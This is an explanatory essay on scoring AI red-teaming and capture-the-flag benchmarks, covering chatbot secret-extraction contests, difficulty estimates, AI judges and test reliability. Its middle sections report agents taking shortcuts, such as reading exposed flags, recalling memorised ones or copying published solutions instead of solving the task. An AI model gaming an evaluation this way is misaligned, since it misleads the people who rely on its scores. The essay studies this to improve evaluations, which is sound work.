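| Mumble | Medium | 26 | 14 (54%) | 128.2 |
| Brig 1 | Medium | 90 | 5 (6%) | 2,439.9 |
| Brig 2 | Medium | 39 | 2 (5%) | 2,099.3 |
| Turtle | Hard | 69 | 4 (6%) | 1,296.5 |

On average, the difficulty labels match success rates fairly well. Across all 12 models in AIRTBench, agents succeeded in 31.7 per cent of runs on easy challenges, 10.7 per cent on medium ones and 1.8 per cent on hard ones. The labels are less reliable for individual challenges. Users solved Mumble, a medium challenge, more often than they solved 10 of the 19 easy challenges in the records. The two Brig challenges are also labelled medium, but their solve rates were about the same as Turtle's.

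A low solve rate does not prove that a challenge is hard, because the rate also depends on who tried it. Extractor had more users than any other challenge in the records, and many of them may have been beginners who looked at it briefly and left. But the AI agents, which could not give up early, did even worse. Only one model solved Extractor, in one of its ten runs. The "easy" label therefore seems wrong, at least for those agents.

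Turtle suggests a different problem, which is that a challenge can be hard because few people think of the right approach, even if that approach takes only a few steps. Only one person solved Turtle when it first appeared, at a contest in Singapore in October 2024. Three models later solved it once each in ten runs. Llama 4 17B took six turns, compared with 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 41 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it succeeded in just 1 per cent of its runs overall. Dawson and colleagues suggest that Llama may have a specialised ability that its overall score hides, but one success in ten runs is weak evidence for that because it could be luck.

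The average human times are even harder to interpret. The average for Brig 1 is 2,440 hours, or 305 eight-hour working days. The five people who solved it cannot have worked on it for that long, so the figure must include the nights, and probably the months, when they were doing something else. One person who returns to a challenge much later can also distort the average. If nine people need an hour each and a tenth finishes 1,000 hours after starting, the average is about 101 hours.

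This undermines the paper's comparison of speed. Dawson and colleagues report that agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. On Turtle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful run took 8.9 minutes, so by the published human average it was about 8,700 times as fast. If the human solvers had actually worked for ten hours each, the factor would be

600 minutes ÷ 8.9 minutes ≈ 67.

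Both times also leave out failures, which were nine of Claude's ten runs and 65 of the 69 users.

Piece of Cake allows a better comparison because its human solvers took half an hour on average, which leaves little room for time away from the keyboard. The nine models that solved it averaged between 0.4 and 3.7 minutes, roughly 8 to 75 times as fast. This is only one easy challenge, but it suggests that the agents were much faster and that the factor of 5,000 comes mostly from how the human times were recorded.

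First-solve time is the time from a challenge's release until the first team captures its flag. It avoids some of these problems because contest teams all start at a known moment and have a reason to work quickly, so the fastest team's time is unlikely to include weeks of inactivity. Cybench, a benchmark for AI agents, uses it to measure difficulty. Its 40 professional-level tasks come from four contests, according to *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026).

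The first-solve time depends on how many teams compete. If each team would need ten hours on average and is equally likely to find the answer at any moment, the expected first-solve time is ten hours divided by the number of teams, or one hour with 10 teams and six minutes with 100. Real teams need some time to read the task, so the effect would be smaller in practice. First-solve time also depends on which challenges the best teams open first, so an easy challenge near the bottom of the list may look harder than it is. An agent that matches a first-solve time of 20 minutes has equalled the fastest team on that task, which is much harder than matching the average team.

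### Weights for whole contests

A team that wins a beginners' contest has achieved less than one that wins a contest for experts. CTFtime, a website that lists security contests and ranks teams across them, gives each contest a weight for this reason. The results that CTFtime (2026) published for a contest in April, with 663 teams, fit the formula

rating points = weight × (team's points ÷ winner's points + 1 ÷ team's place),

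with a weight of about 48.64. The team in third place had 5,472 contest points and the winner had 6,472, so the third team received

48.64 × (5,472 ÷ 6,472 + 1 ÷ 3) ≈ 57.3 rating points.

The team in second place had as many contest points as the winner but received 73.0 rating points instead of 97.3, entirely because of its place. A contest in March, also listed by CTFtime (2026), gave its winner 50 rating points, which implies a weight of 25. Only a team's ten best results count towards its rating for the year, according to CTFtime's *Rating is counted per-year*, so a team cannot keep raising its rating just by entering more contests.

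The weight comes mainly from a vote. According to CTFtime's *WTF is CTF?*, players can vote during the contest and for a week afterwards, but the organisers and the winning team cannot. A new contest can get a weight of at most 25. An established one can usually get at most 1.5 times its previous weight, or twice if it is an attack-and-defence contest. These limits make it harder for a group of friends to inflate a contest's weight, but they also mean that an excellent new contest needs several years to catch up with an old one.

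Voters judge more than difficulty. SekaiCTF had a weight of 55 in 2025, so the highest possible vote was 82.5, and the result was 79.25 (CTFtime, 2025). In comments on the voting page, some players explained that they gave 82 because the challenges were hard, while two gave 30 and 35 because one challenge could not be solved and had wasted their weekend (CTFtime, 2025). In a vote on another contest, one player gave 60 out of 100, apparently because AI could solve all but three of the challenges (CTFtime, 2026). A contest's weight may therefore fall as AI improves, even if the challenges remain as hard for people.

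Researchers have also used the weights to compare the difficulty of sets of tasks. Lee and colleagues ran AI agents on five live contests and on NYU CTF Bench, a benchmark made from contests held between 2017 and 2023. The agents solved about 6 per cent of the live tasks and 14 per cent of the older ones. The live tasks may have been harder, or the models may have seen solutions to the older ones in training. The weights averaged 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the older ones. The researchers concluded that the two sets were broadly similar in difficulty but called the weights only a "coarse proxy".

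Their caution is justified. Three of the five live contests had weights between 24.4 and 24.8, just below the limit for new contests, so voters may have wanted to rate them higher. A contest's weight is also a poor guide to how hard its easiest tasks are. UIUCTF had the highest weight of the five, 69.35, and 65 per cent of its teams solved at least one challenge. At CubeCTF, which had a weight of 24.71, only 35 per cent did. An agent that solves only a few tasks may therefore do better at the contest with the higher weight.

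### How an exam sets its pass mark

To decide who passes, exam designers need a cut score, the lowest passing score. OffSec does not explain why it chose 75 points. For many written exams, designers set the cut score by asking experts to judge each question. In one common procedure, the Angoff method, each expert estimates the chance that a candidate just good enough to pass would answer each question correctly. The cut score is the sum of these chances, averaged over the experts.

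Suppose an exam has five questions and the experts put the chances at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The cut score is their sum, 3.3 out of 5, or 66 per cent. If a second version has harder questions, with chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, its cut score is 2.6 out of 5, or 52 per cent. A candidate who gets the harder version needs fewer correct answers to show the same ability.

Exam companies often convert such results to a common scale so that candidates can compare them. Microsoft's *Exam scoring and score reports* describes a scale from 1 to 1,000 for its technical exams, with a pass mark of 700. The percentage of points needed to reach 700 depends on how difficult experts judged the questions to be, so it is not necessarily 70 per cent. In the example, 66 per cent on the first version and 52 per cent on the second would both become 700.

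EC-Council also sets a separate cut score for each version of an exam, and says it can be from 60 to 85 per cent. If all 70 questions in COASP carried equal marks, a candidate would need 42 correct answers at the lowest cut score and 60 at the highest, so someone with 50 could pass one version and fail another. This is fair if the version with the higher cut score really is that much easier, but it makes the result depend heavily on the experts' ratings.

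Experts can misjudge a question, as Dreadnode seems to have done with Extractor. Microsoft therefore includes some unscored questions in its exams to collect data on them, and candidates do not know which ones are unscored. Including unscored tasks would be difficult in an exam like OSAI, because a trial machine could take up hours of a candidate's time.

An attack chain also complicates the experts' task. Suppose a barely qualified candidate must break into three machines in order, and has an 80 per cent chance of breaking into each one she reaches. Her chances of capturing the three flags are 80, 64 and 51 per cent. If the machines carry equal points, she will earn 65 per cent of the points on average. Experts who judged each machine separately would set the cut score at 80 per cent, which is too strict. They need to estimate her chance of reaching each machine as well as her chance of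 breaking into it.

### A common scale for people and challenges

Solve rates mix the difficulty of a challenge with the ability of the people who tried it. Item response theory, a branch of statistics used in educational testing, estimates both from a record of who solved what. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

chance of solving = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

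The model puts ability and difficulty on the same scale. A participant whose ability equals a challenge's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The chance is 73 per cent if her ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27 per cent if it is one unit below.

Suppose beginners with an ability of −1 try to break one chatbot, and experts with an ability of 1 try to break another. Each group succeeds 27 per cent of the time, so the solve rates make the chatbots look equally secure. In the model, that success rate means a chatbot's difficulty is one unit above the group's ability, so the first chatbot has a difficulty of 0 and the second has a difficulty of 2. The beginners would be expected to break the second chatbot only about 5 per cent of the time, so a telephone company choosing between the two defences should prefer the second.

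If everyone attempts the same challenges, the Rasch model gives the same estimate of ability to everyone with the same number of solves, whichever challenges they solved. Someone who solves a hard challenge but misses an easy one gets no extra credit, because the unexpected failure offsets the unexpected success. More complex versions of the model give more weight to the challenges that best separate strong participants from weak ones, which need not be the hardest.

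Contest organisers have a different reason to offer more points for hard challenges, which is to encourage people to try them. Participants choose what to work on, and few would spend a day on a difficult target if they could earn as much from an easy one in ten minutes. Points set for this purpose may be a poor measure of participants' ability, so organisers could use them to award prizes and do a separate analysis for research.

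The model can also help designers find challenges that do not measure the same skill as the rest. If weak participants often solved Turtle while strong ones failed, the results would not fit the formula, and the designers would have reason to check Turtle for a shortcut or an unusual trick. Llama 4's single success is too little evidence of this pattern.

A model can place different groups on one scale only if the data connect them. In the example, the beginners and experts would need to have attempted some of the same chatbots, because otherwise the model could not separate each group's skill from the difficulty of its chatbots. An analysis of the SaTML results should treat a defence that a team never attacked as missing data, not as a failure. The estimates may still be wrong if teams avoided defences they expected to fail against. The Gandalf experiment suits this analysis better because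 the researchers assigned targets at random.

Estimating the solve rate of a rarely solved challenge precisely takes many participants. Four of 69 users solved Turtle, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its solve rate is about 2 to 14 per cent. For Extractor, which 212 of 768 users solved, it is about 25 to 31 per cent. AIRTBench has thousands of runs but only 12 models. Repeated runs do not make up for the small number of models, because they show how reliable each model is but not how other participants would do.

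The Rasch model also assumes that, for a person of given ability, solving one challenge does not affect the chance of solving another. OSAI's attack chains break this assumption. An analyst could treat each chain as a single item with several possible scores, but the exam would then have very few items.

A chatbot may become much harder to break when its developer updates the underlying model, even if the system prompt and filters stay the same, whereas a multiple-choice question changes only when someone edits it. Organisers who want to reuse a difficulty estimate therefore have to keep the same model version or collect new results after every update.

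## What does a captured flag prove about skill?

Suppose a tester extracts the flag from a practice chatbot, and the telephone company then hires her to test its own. The company has made several assumptions between the flag and the job offer. Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes writing such assumptions out as an argument, so that others can check each step. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain his approach for medical training and describe four steps. For the tester, they would be:

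- scoring: the flag shows that she attacked the practice chatbot successfully
- generalisation: she would do about as well on other chatbots of the same kind
- extrapolation: she would also do well on a real company's chatbot
- decision: her result is a good enough reason to hire her.

If the scoring step fails, the other three steps are unsupported. According to *The interpretation-use argument*, Kane offers the four steps as examples "and not as a checklist". A contest organiser who only wants to award a prize may need just the scoring step. Broader claims need more evidence, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out when it applies Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks.

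The server in a capture-the-flag exercise checks only that the submitted string is correct, so a captured flag doesn't prove the claim that the tester obtained it by attacking the chatbot.

### The case for flags

Checking a flag takes almost no effort. AIRTBench had about 8,000 runs, and marking them by hand at an hour each would have taken one person about four years of full-time work. Dawson and colleagues attribute much of the success of programming benchmarks to easy automatic checking, and chose flags for the same reason.

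No judge is needed to verify a flag either, so a losing contestant has little to dispute. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, by contrast, participants could appeal the AI judges' decisions.

Flag-based scoring also credits solutions that the designer did not foresee. The three models that solved Turtle, one of AIRTBench's hardest challenges, each exploited a different weakness, and each got full credit. A grader comparing their work with a single reference solution might have rejected two of them. But this also means that the same flag can represent three different skills.

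### Wrong flags

The 12 models on AIRTBench submitted 73,182 wrong flags, an average of 8.8 per run. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted 803 in one run. SaTML allowed ten guesses per defence, and a team that used all ten without success scored nothing for it.

Even if the agents had aimed all 73,182 guesses at one of SaTML's six-character secrets, their chance of hitting it would have been about 1 in 776,000. A limit matters more when the attacker already has part of the answer. If only the capitalisation of six letters is still unknown, ten guesses at the 64 possibilities give her a

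10 ÷ 64 ≈ 16 per cent

chance. An agent with 803 guesses could try all 64.

The final score also leaves out how many wrong flags a model submitted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet submitted about 29 wrong flags for every successful run, DeepSeek R1 about 91 and GPT-4.5 about 5. Some were hardly guesses, such as a string that repeated the word "final" several times. Wrong flags do no harm in a contest because the server rejects them, but a client who pays for a security test has no such server and would have to investigate every false report of a break-in.

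Dawson and colleagues suggest that submitting many wrong flags can be part of useful exploration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall, made 71 failed submissions on one challenge before it succeeded. Reporting the number of wrong flags separately would let readers decide how much they matter for their purpose.

### Successes in the wrong chat

At SaTML, attackers had to name the chat where they found the secret, and the organisers labelled that chat a success. Debenedetti and colleagues describe two ways this label can be wrong. An attacker might extract the secret over several chats, perhaps one character in each, and only the last would count as successful. Or an attacker might find the secret in one chat but not submit it, for example because it could be a decoy, and later open an empty chat to submit the guess.

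In both cases the team gets the credit it deserves, but the data about individual chats are wrong. A researcher who used them to train an attack detector would teach it that an empty chat is a successful attack and that a real leak is a failure. If the attacker never submits the secret, the contest also fails to record a leak that a company would want to know about.

The organisers checked a sample and found both errors rare enough to treat as noise. They could not easily correct the labels automatically. Attackers often made the chatbot disguise the secret to get it past the filters, so searching the chats for the exact string would miss many leaks.

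### How agents obtain their flags

A more serious problem is the shortcut solve, in which a participant gets the flag without using the skill the task was built to test. He et al. conclude from 81 papers on AI penetration testing that a record of solved and unsolved tasks alone cannot distinguish real ability from a good fit to the benchmark.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, measured how common shortcuts are by running six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, for a total of 1,435 attempts. Three models were American (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2). All six used the same harness, and an attempt counted as a failure once it had cost $3.

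The harness recorded every command and its output. The researchers sorted these by time and found where the flag first appeared. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then separately looked for an earlier step in which the agent had exploited the target. If there was one, the flag counted as genuine. If the flag had appeared only in the agent's reasoning, human reviewers decided where it came from.

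The agents obtained 1,056 flags. The table shows how, using the Claude judge's labels.

| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the target, after an attack visible in the record | 770 | 72.9% |
| By reasoning that human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| From the target, without a visible attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| From memory or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

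The last three rows add up to 16.2 per cent, which Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Most of these flags were exposed, meaning the agent could read them without breaking anything. Capturing an exposed flag is weak evidence of skill, but a real intruder would use an exposed password, so the result could still be useful to a company checking its own system.

The 115 flags obtained by reasoning, however, should not count as failures if the task is meant to test code-breaking. An agent that works out a coded message without running a program has solved the problem, even though the record contains no attack.

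Memory and outside sources account for few flags here, but they matter more in other settings. Lee and colleagues compare old and live contests in CTFusion, from which He and colleagues list 71 cases of memorised flags. Milner and colleagues report that an agent's score rose from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent when Lee's team gave it web search, and that several of its flags came from published solutions.

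Two runs in the new study show how an agent can capture a flag without solving the challenge. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to examine, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target and found the flag in a solution the contest's organisers had published online. Neither agent had a chance to solve its challenge properly, so it would have been fairest to discard both runs.

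### Differences between benchmarks

The share of genuine flags varied greatly between benchmarks. The table shows the median for the six models, and the last column includes flags obtained by confirmed reasoning.

| Benchmark | Runs that produced a flag | Flags with a visible attack | Flags without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% | 14% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% | 19% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% | 36% |
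| Cybench | 36% | 62% | 38% |

Cybench was the hardest of the four and had the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31.0 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent on CTFTiny. The rates per run were closer, with agents obtaining an unsupported flag in roughly 11 of every 100 runs on Cybench and 7 of every 100 on CTFTiny. The shares differ so much mainly because genuine solves were rare on Cybench. A few shortcuts can therefore make up much of the score on a hard benchmark.

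When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with a visible attack, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The size of the drop depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. The average drop ranged from 11.4 points on CTFTiny to 29.8 on InterCode-CTF. The models' ranking also changed. On the Hack The Box challenges, the old and new rankings were almost unrelated, although with only six models, a few swaps between close scores can cause this.

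Removing bad challenges would not solve the problem, because only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. In 40.3 per cent of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, models captured some flags with a visible attack and others without one, so the same challenge could be a fair test of one agent and not of another.

There is no quick way to spot the shortcuts either. The researchers' keyword search on the command that first revealed each flag marked 29.0 per cent of unsupported flags as suspicious, but also 28.2 per cent of those obtained by a visible attack. The same command can be a sensible way to examine a program or a way to read a flag left in it, and only the earlier steps show which.

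The labels seem fairly reliable. Security researchers reviewed 92 runs without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 93.5 per cent of the genuine solves and 86.7 per cent of the exposed flags. If the reviewers were right in every disagreement and the sample was typical, about 50 genuine solves would lose that label and about 20 exposed flags would gain it, lowering the genuine share only from 73 to 70 per cent. But all the agents used one harness, and on very easy challenges even a human reviewer cannot always tell an attack from a shortcut. Milner and Shao also helped create CTFTiny, the benchmark that came out best.

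Shortcuts can also affect how future agents behave, because developers use capture-the-flag challenges for training as well as testing. Milner and colleagues point to CTF-Dojo, a project that trained agents on 486 successful runs. A run counted as successful if it produced the correct flag, so the training data could have included runs that used a shortcut.

### Flags from LLM applications

These were general security tasks, such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and analysing programs, so the percentages do not apply directly to LLM applications, though some of the causes do.

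Memory should matter less in a contest like SaTML, where each defence had its own random secret. No model could have seen that secret in training, and no published solution could contain it, though one could still give away the method. On AIRTBench, nearly all the challenges were public and the agents had internet access, so some may have had such help. Dawson and colleagues published their data, so others should be able to check.

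Exposed flags are harder to define when the target is a chatbot, because there is no clear line between asking and attacking in a conversation. If the telephone company's chatbot reveals a password to anyone who asks, a participant who gets it has broken a rule of the contest's imaginary company but has shown almost no skill. Milner and colleagues matched each command to published lists of attack techniques for websites and other software. An auditor of chatbot contests would need a similar list of persuasion techniques.

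The finding probably applies most directly to exercises where the application is part of a larger network. In OffSec's OSAI exam, each flag is a file on a machine. A candidate who reached the file through an ordinary server flaw, without attacking the AI system, would capture the same flag. OffSec's marker could detect this because candidates must document every step, but a contest server could not.

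### Checkpoints and partial credit

A missing flag can also hide skill. An agent may understand an attack perfectly but fail because its tool calls are malformed, and a SaTML attacker who got every letter right but the capitalization wrong scored zero. Partial credit rewards participants for the steps they completed.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark based on this idea. It has ten fairly easy challenges in which an agent attacks a separate computer. The researchers divided a published solution to each challenge into checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting access to an ordinary user's account. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it completes within 60 steps. The researchers ran ten models three times on each challenge.

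In early trials, no agent obtained the final flag in any of the ten, so a test that counted only those flags would have scored every agent at zero. Counting checkpoints showed differences between them. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35 per cent of the checkpoints, four other models between 20 and 22 per cent, and the weakest 5 per cent. The researchers had excluded expensive models, and more capable models have since appeared, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

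Somebody has to decide whether an agent reached each checkpoint, which brings back the judge that flags avoid. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore tested how well different markers agree, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction is important because most checkpoints are failures. If two markers each reject 80 per cent of checkpoints at random, they will still agree on

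(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68 per cent

of them. Markers who really agree on 90 per cent would then have a kappa of only 0.69.

Four people marked 60 recorded runs, with two people marking each run. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.78, so the checkpoints were clear enough to apply consistently. But marking a run often took several hours at first, and still took most of an hour with practice.

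The researchers then replaced the human markers with two language models, one to summarise the record and one to compare the summary with the checkpoints. This cut the time to a few minutes. The best pair, Gemini 3 Flash as summariser and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human markers. With the same judge and GPT-4.1 Nano as summariser, kappa fell to 0.38. With Grok 4.1 Fast as summariser, it was negative with all four judges. A good judge cannot recover evidence that the summary has lost or distorted, so anyone who uses such a system needs to test both models together against human markers.

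The checkpoints also have weaknesses, because they follow one published solution, which may leave out steps or describe only one of several routes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no alternative routes in the runs they marked by hand, but such routes would be common with chatbots, which people can persuade in many ways. For example, the three solutions to Turtle would have needed three lists of checkpoints.

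Every checkpoint also counts the same, although later ones are often harder. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost, so their scores mainly reflect how well they started. An agent that scores 35 per cent is not necessarily a third of the way to a successful attack, since an intruder who completes half the steps towards the telephone company's customer records may still have none of them.

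Some contests can give partial credit without a judge. LLMail-Inject recorded separate results for each attempt, such as whether the assistant had used its email tool, and these could serve as checkpoints that are as easy to verify as a flag. This works only for steps that leave a definite trace in the system, and many steps in a conversation do not.

### An AI judge for the whole attempt

Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, also grade the quality of the attack. Their system, CTFJudge, summarises an agent's attempt and an expert's written solution. A language model then compares the two and scores the attempt on six qualities: understanding of the weakness, thoroughness of reconnaissance, method of attack, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The CTF Competency Index is the average of the six scores.

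Shao and colleagues tested seven models on the 50 challenges in CTFTiny. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 24, but Pro scored higher on the index. They conclude that Pro worked in a more structured way, while Flash relied more on trying many things. Within the index, marks for reconnaissance and for understanding the weakness were similar in successful and failed attempts, but marks for method, efficiency and adaptability were much lower in the failed ones.

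This could help a developer improve an agent, but it is doubtful whether Pro was the better attacker. The judge compares each attempt with a single expert solution, so it may mark down an unusual approach that works. A disorganised attack that gets a chatbot to leak an address still harms the company that runs it.

The way the index combines the marks is also questionable. Shao and colleagues give the six qualities equal weight because an agent needs all of them to find a flag. But an average lets strength in one make up for complete failure in another. An agent with 0.9 for five qualities and 0 for its method of attack would have an index of

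(5 × 0.9 + 0) ÷ 6 = 0.75,

although by the researchers' own reasoning it could not have found the flag. They acknowledge that the fixed weights may not suit unusual tasks.

The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the model with the highest index was Claude Sonnet 4, from the same company. Sonnet 4 also solved the most challenges, so its lead may be entirely deserved. But Shao and colleagues, unlike Al-Kaswan and colleagues, do not compare the judge's marks with human ones, so readers cannot rule out a bias towards the company's own model. In the later study, Milner, Shao and their colleagues used judges from two companies for this reason, and asked them the narrower question of whether an attack came before the flag.

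### Reports marked by people

A human expert can recognise an unusual solution and judge whether the candidate's explanation makes sense. This is the strongest argument for the written reports that OSAI and similar exams require. But the result then depends partly on who marks the report. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes this as one of the sources of error in practical tests for soldiers.

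The human markers of DeepRed agreed well, but they had a list of yes-or-no questions and a complete record of what the agent had done, which exam markers may lack. An exam candidate writes her own report and can leave out failed attempts. An exam company could reduce this problem by recording the session and letting the marker check the report against the recording.

Marking also takes a lot of time. DeepRed's main experiment had 300 runs, so two markers spending an hour each on every run would have needed 600 hours between them. A contest with thousands of participants could not mark every solve this way, but it could review the winners' attempts and a random sample of the rest. Milner and colleagues saved time by having people review only the 127 flags (12 per cent of the total) that had first appeared in an agent's reasoning.

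## Would a score hold on a second attempt, on other tasks and at work?

Even if a candidate earned every flag honestly and the markers read her report fairly, her result describes one day's work on one set of targets. The telephone company that wants to hire her also needs to know whether she would get the same result next month, do as well against its own chatbot, and be good at the job. In Kane's chain of assumptions, these three come after scoring, and each needs its own evidence.

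### The same test again

An attacker who sends a chatbot the same message twice may get the secret once and a refusal once, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Small differences add up when an AI agent makes many choices in a row. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers who reran an AI security scan on unchanged code, with an unchanged model, and got different numbers of findings. The paper gives a simple upper limit on how often two runs can match. If an agent makes 200 choices, and each has at most a 99 per cent chance of coming out the same way again, the chance that two runs agree throughout is at most

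0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. With the same model, harness and temperature, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An agent that beats another by three points in a single run may therefore have done so by chance.

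Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation between runs. One model still scored from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent, because the computers that run a model round numbers and group requests in slightly different ways each time. A lower temperature can also change what the test measures. Another model solved 31.4 per cent of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 per cent at zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier. If the telephone company's chatbot runs at a normal temperature, a test at zero does not measure the chatbot as customers use it.

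Some models don't let users set the temperature, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 is one of them. The researchers had GPT-5 write test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96 per cent each time, but the number of valid test cases changed for ten of the requirements. A steady success rate can hide changes in individual results, which matters if the company wants to know whether a particular weakness is still there.

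Organisers can do better by repeating each attempt and publishing the spread of results. They can also fix the model version, the harness and the number of tries, and use the real application's settings. The number of tries greatly affects the score, as it did on AIRTBench. One of Bjarnason's agents solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 per cent in all five.

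Organisers only partly control the model version, because its maker may withdraw it. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of a follow-up experiment for this reason. Organisers can avoid the problem by running an open model on their own computers, but the target may then differ from the products that companies use.

### Retakes

A candidate changes between two attempts at an exam, and the exam may change too. OffSec makes candidates wait four weeks after a first failure, eight after a second and twelve after each later one, so a candidate could sit an exam six times within a year if dates are available. Microsoft requires a wait of only 24 hours before the second attempt at most of its exams and 14 days before later ones, but allows no more than five attempts in twelve months.

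Suppose a candidate has a 30 per cent chance of passing each time and learns nothing between attempts. Her chance of passing at least once in six is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88 per cent.

An employer who sees only the certificate cannot tell her apart from someone who would pass nearly every time. She will probably study during the waiting period, though, so a later pass may also reflect real progress.

A candidate who meets the same machines again may succeed by remembering them. OffSec forbids candidates to discuss the OSAI exam or ask for hints online, which protects the tasks from other candidates but doesn't stop her from using what she remembers. New machines prevent that, but they may suit her better or worse than the first ones did. EC-Council sets a separate cut score for each exam version, which corrects for a version that is harder for everyone but not for one that happens to contain the kind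 of target she is worst at.

### A few long tasks or many short ones

Luck of this kind matters more when a test has few tasks. Suppose a tester would succeed at 75 per cent of all the tasks that an exam could reasonably set. Her score on any one exam will differ from 75 per cent because the exam contains only a sample of them. The usual measure of this difference is the standard error, which for independent tasks with equal marks is

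standard error = √(success rate × (1 − success rate) ÷ number of tasks).

With 8 tasks it is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 8), or about 15 percentage points. With 70 tasks it is about 5.

An eight-task exam with a pass mark of 75 per cent often gives the wrong result. A tester who would complete 75 per cent of such tasks in the long run has only a 68 per cent chance of completing at least six, the number needed to pass. A weaker tester, with a long-run rate of 60 per cent, has a 32 per cent chance of passing. On a 70-task exam with the same pass mark, the weaker tester's chance would be less than 1 per cent.

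An exam with eight long tasks may resemble real work more closely than one with 70 short tasks, but it gives candidates fewer chances to recover from a mistake. Without partial credit, a candidate who overlooks one detail may lose an eighth of her marks if it spoils a three-hour task, but only a seventieth if it spoils a five-minute one.

People often calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval as the score plus or minus about two standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this works badly on small tests. For a candidate who completes six of eight tasks, it gives a range from 45 to 105 per cent. For one who completes all eight, the standard error is zero, as if she were certain to succeed every time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend methods such as the Wilson interval, which gives about 41 to 93 per cent for six out of eight and 68 to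 100 per cent for all eight. Even in simulated tests with 100 questions, the usual "95 per cent" intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time.

Linked tasks make the score less precise still. Suppose the eight tasks form two chains of four, and a candidate who breaks into the first machine of a chain always completes the rest. The exam then contains only two independent results, and its standard error is

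√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2) ≈ 31 percentage points.

Real chains are less extreme, since a candidate can get stuck halfway. Miller found the same effect in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

Repeating the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in a score less than adding new ones. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100 per cent. His formula implies that ten attempts at each task would then reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) to 40 per cent of its original value, while ten times as many tasks would reduce it to 10 per cent. AIRTBench's 700 runs per model therefore provide less information about how a model would perform on other tasks than 700 different challenges would.

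A comparison between two participants is often more precise than either score alone if both attempt the same tasks. If both find the same tasks hard, an unlucky selection of tasks lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference between them partly cancels out.

### Good at one task, poor at the next

People have particular strengths, but the standard error is calculated as if success were a matter of chance. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) measured how much these strengths matter in practical tests, using results from schoolchildren doing science and mathematics and from US servicemen doing parts of their jobs. In the Marine Corps study, two examiners watched 150 riflemen carry out 35 tasks, including installing a field telephone, giving first aid and measuring distances on a map. In the Navy study, 26 machinist's mates did 11 tasks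 in a ship's engine room.

The researchers then divided the variation in scores among its sources. Examiners added little variation, because two trained people watching the same performance gave nearly the same marks. The largest source in every case was that people differed in which tasks they did well. One rifleman, for example, did well with the telephone and badly with the map, while another did the opposite.

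| Group | Variation due to the combination of person and task | Reliability with one task | Tasks needed for a reliability of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, science experiments | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| Pupils, California science test | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Reliability here means how consistently a test would rank the same people if it used other tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *r* is the reliability with one task, the reliability with *n* comparable tasks is

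*n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

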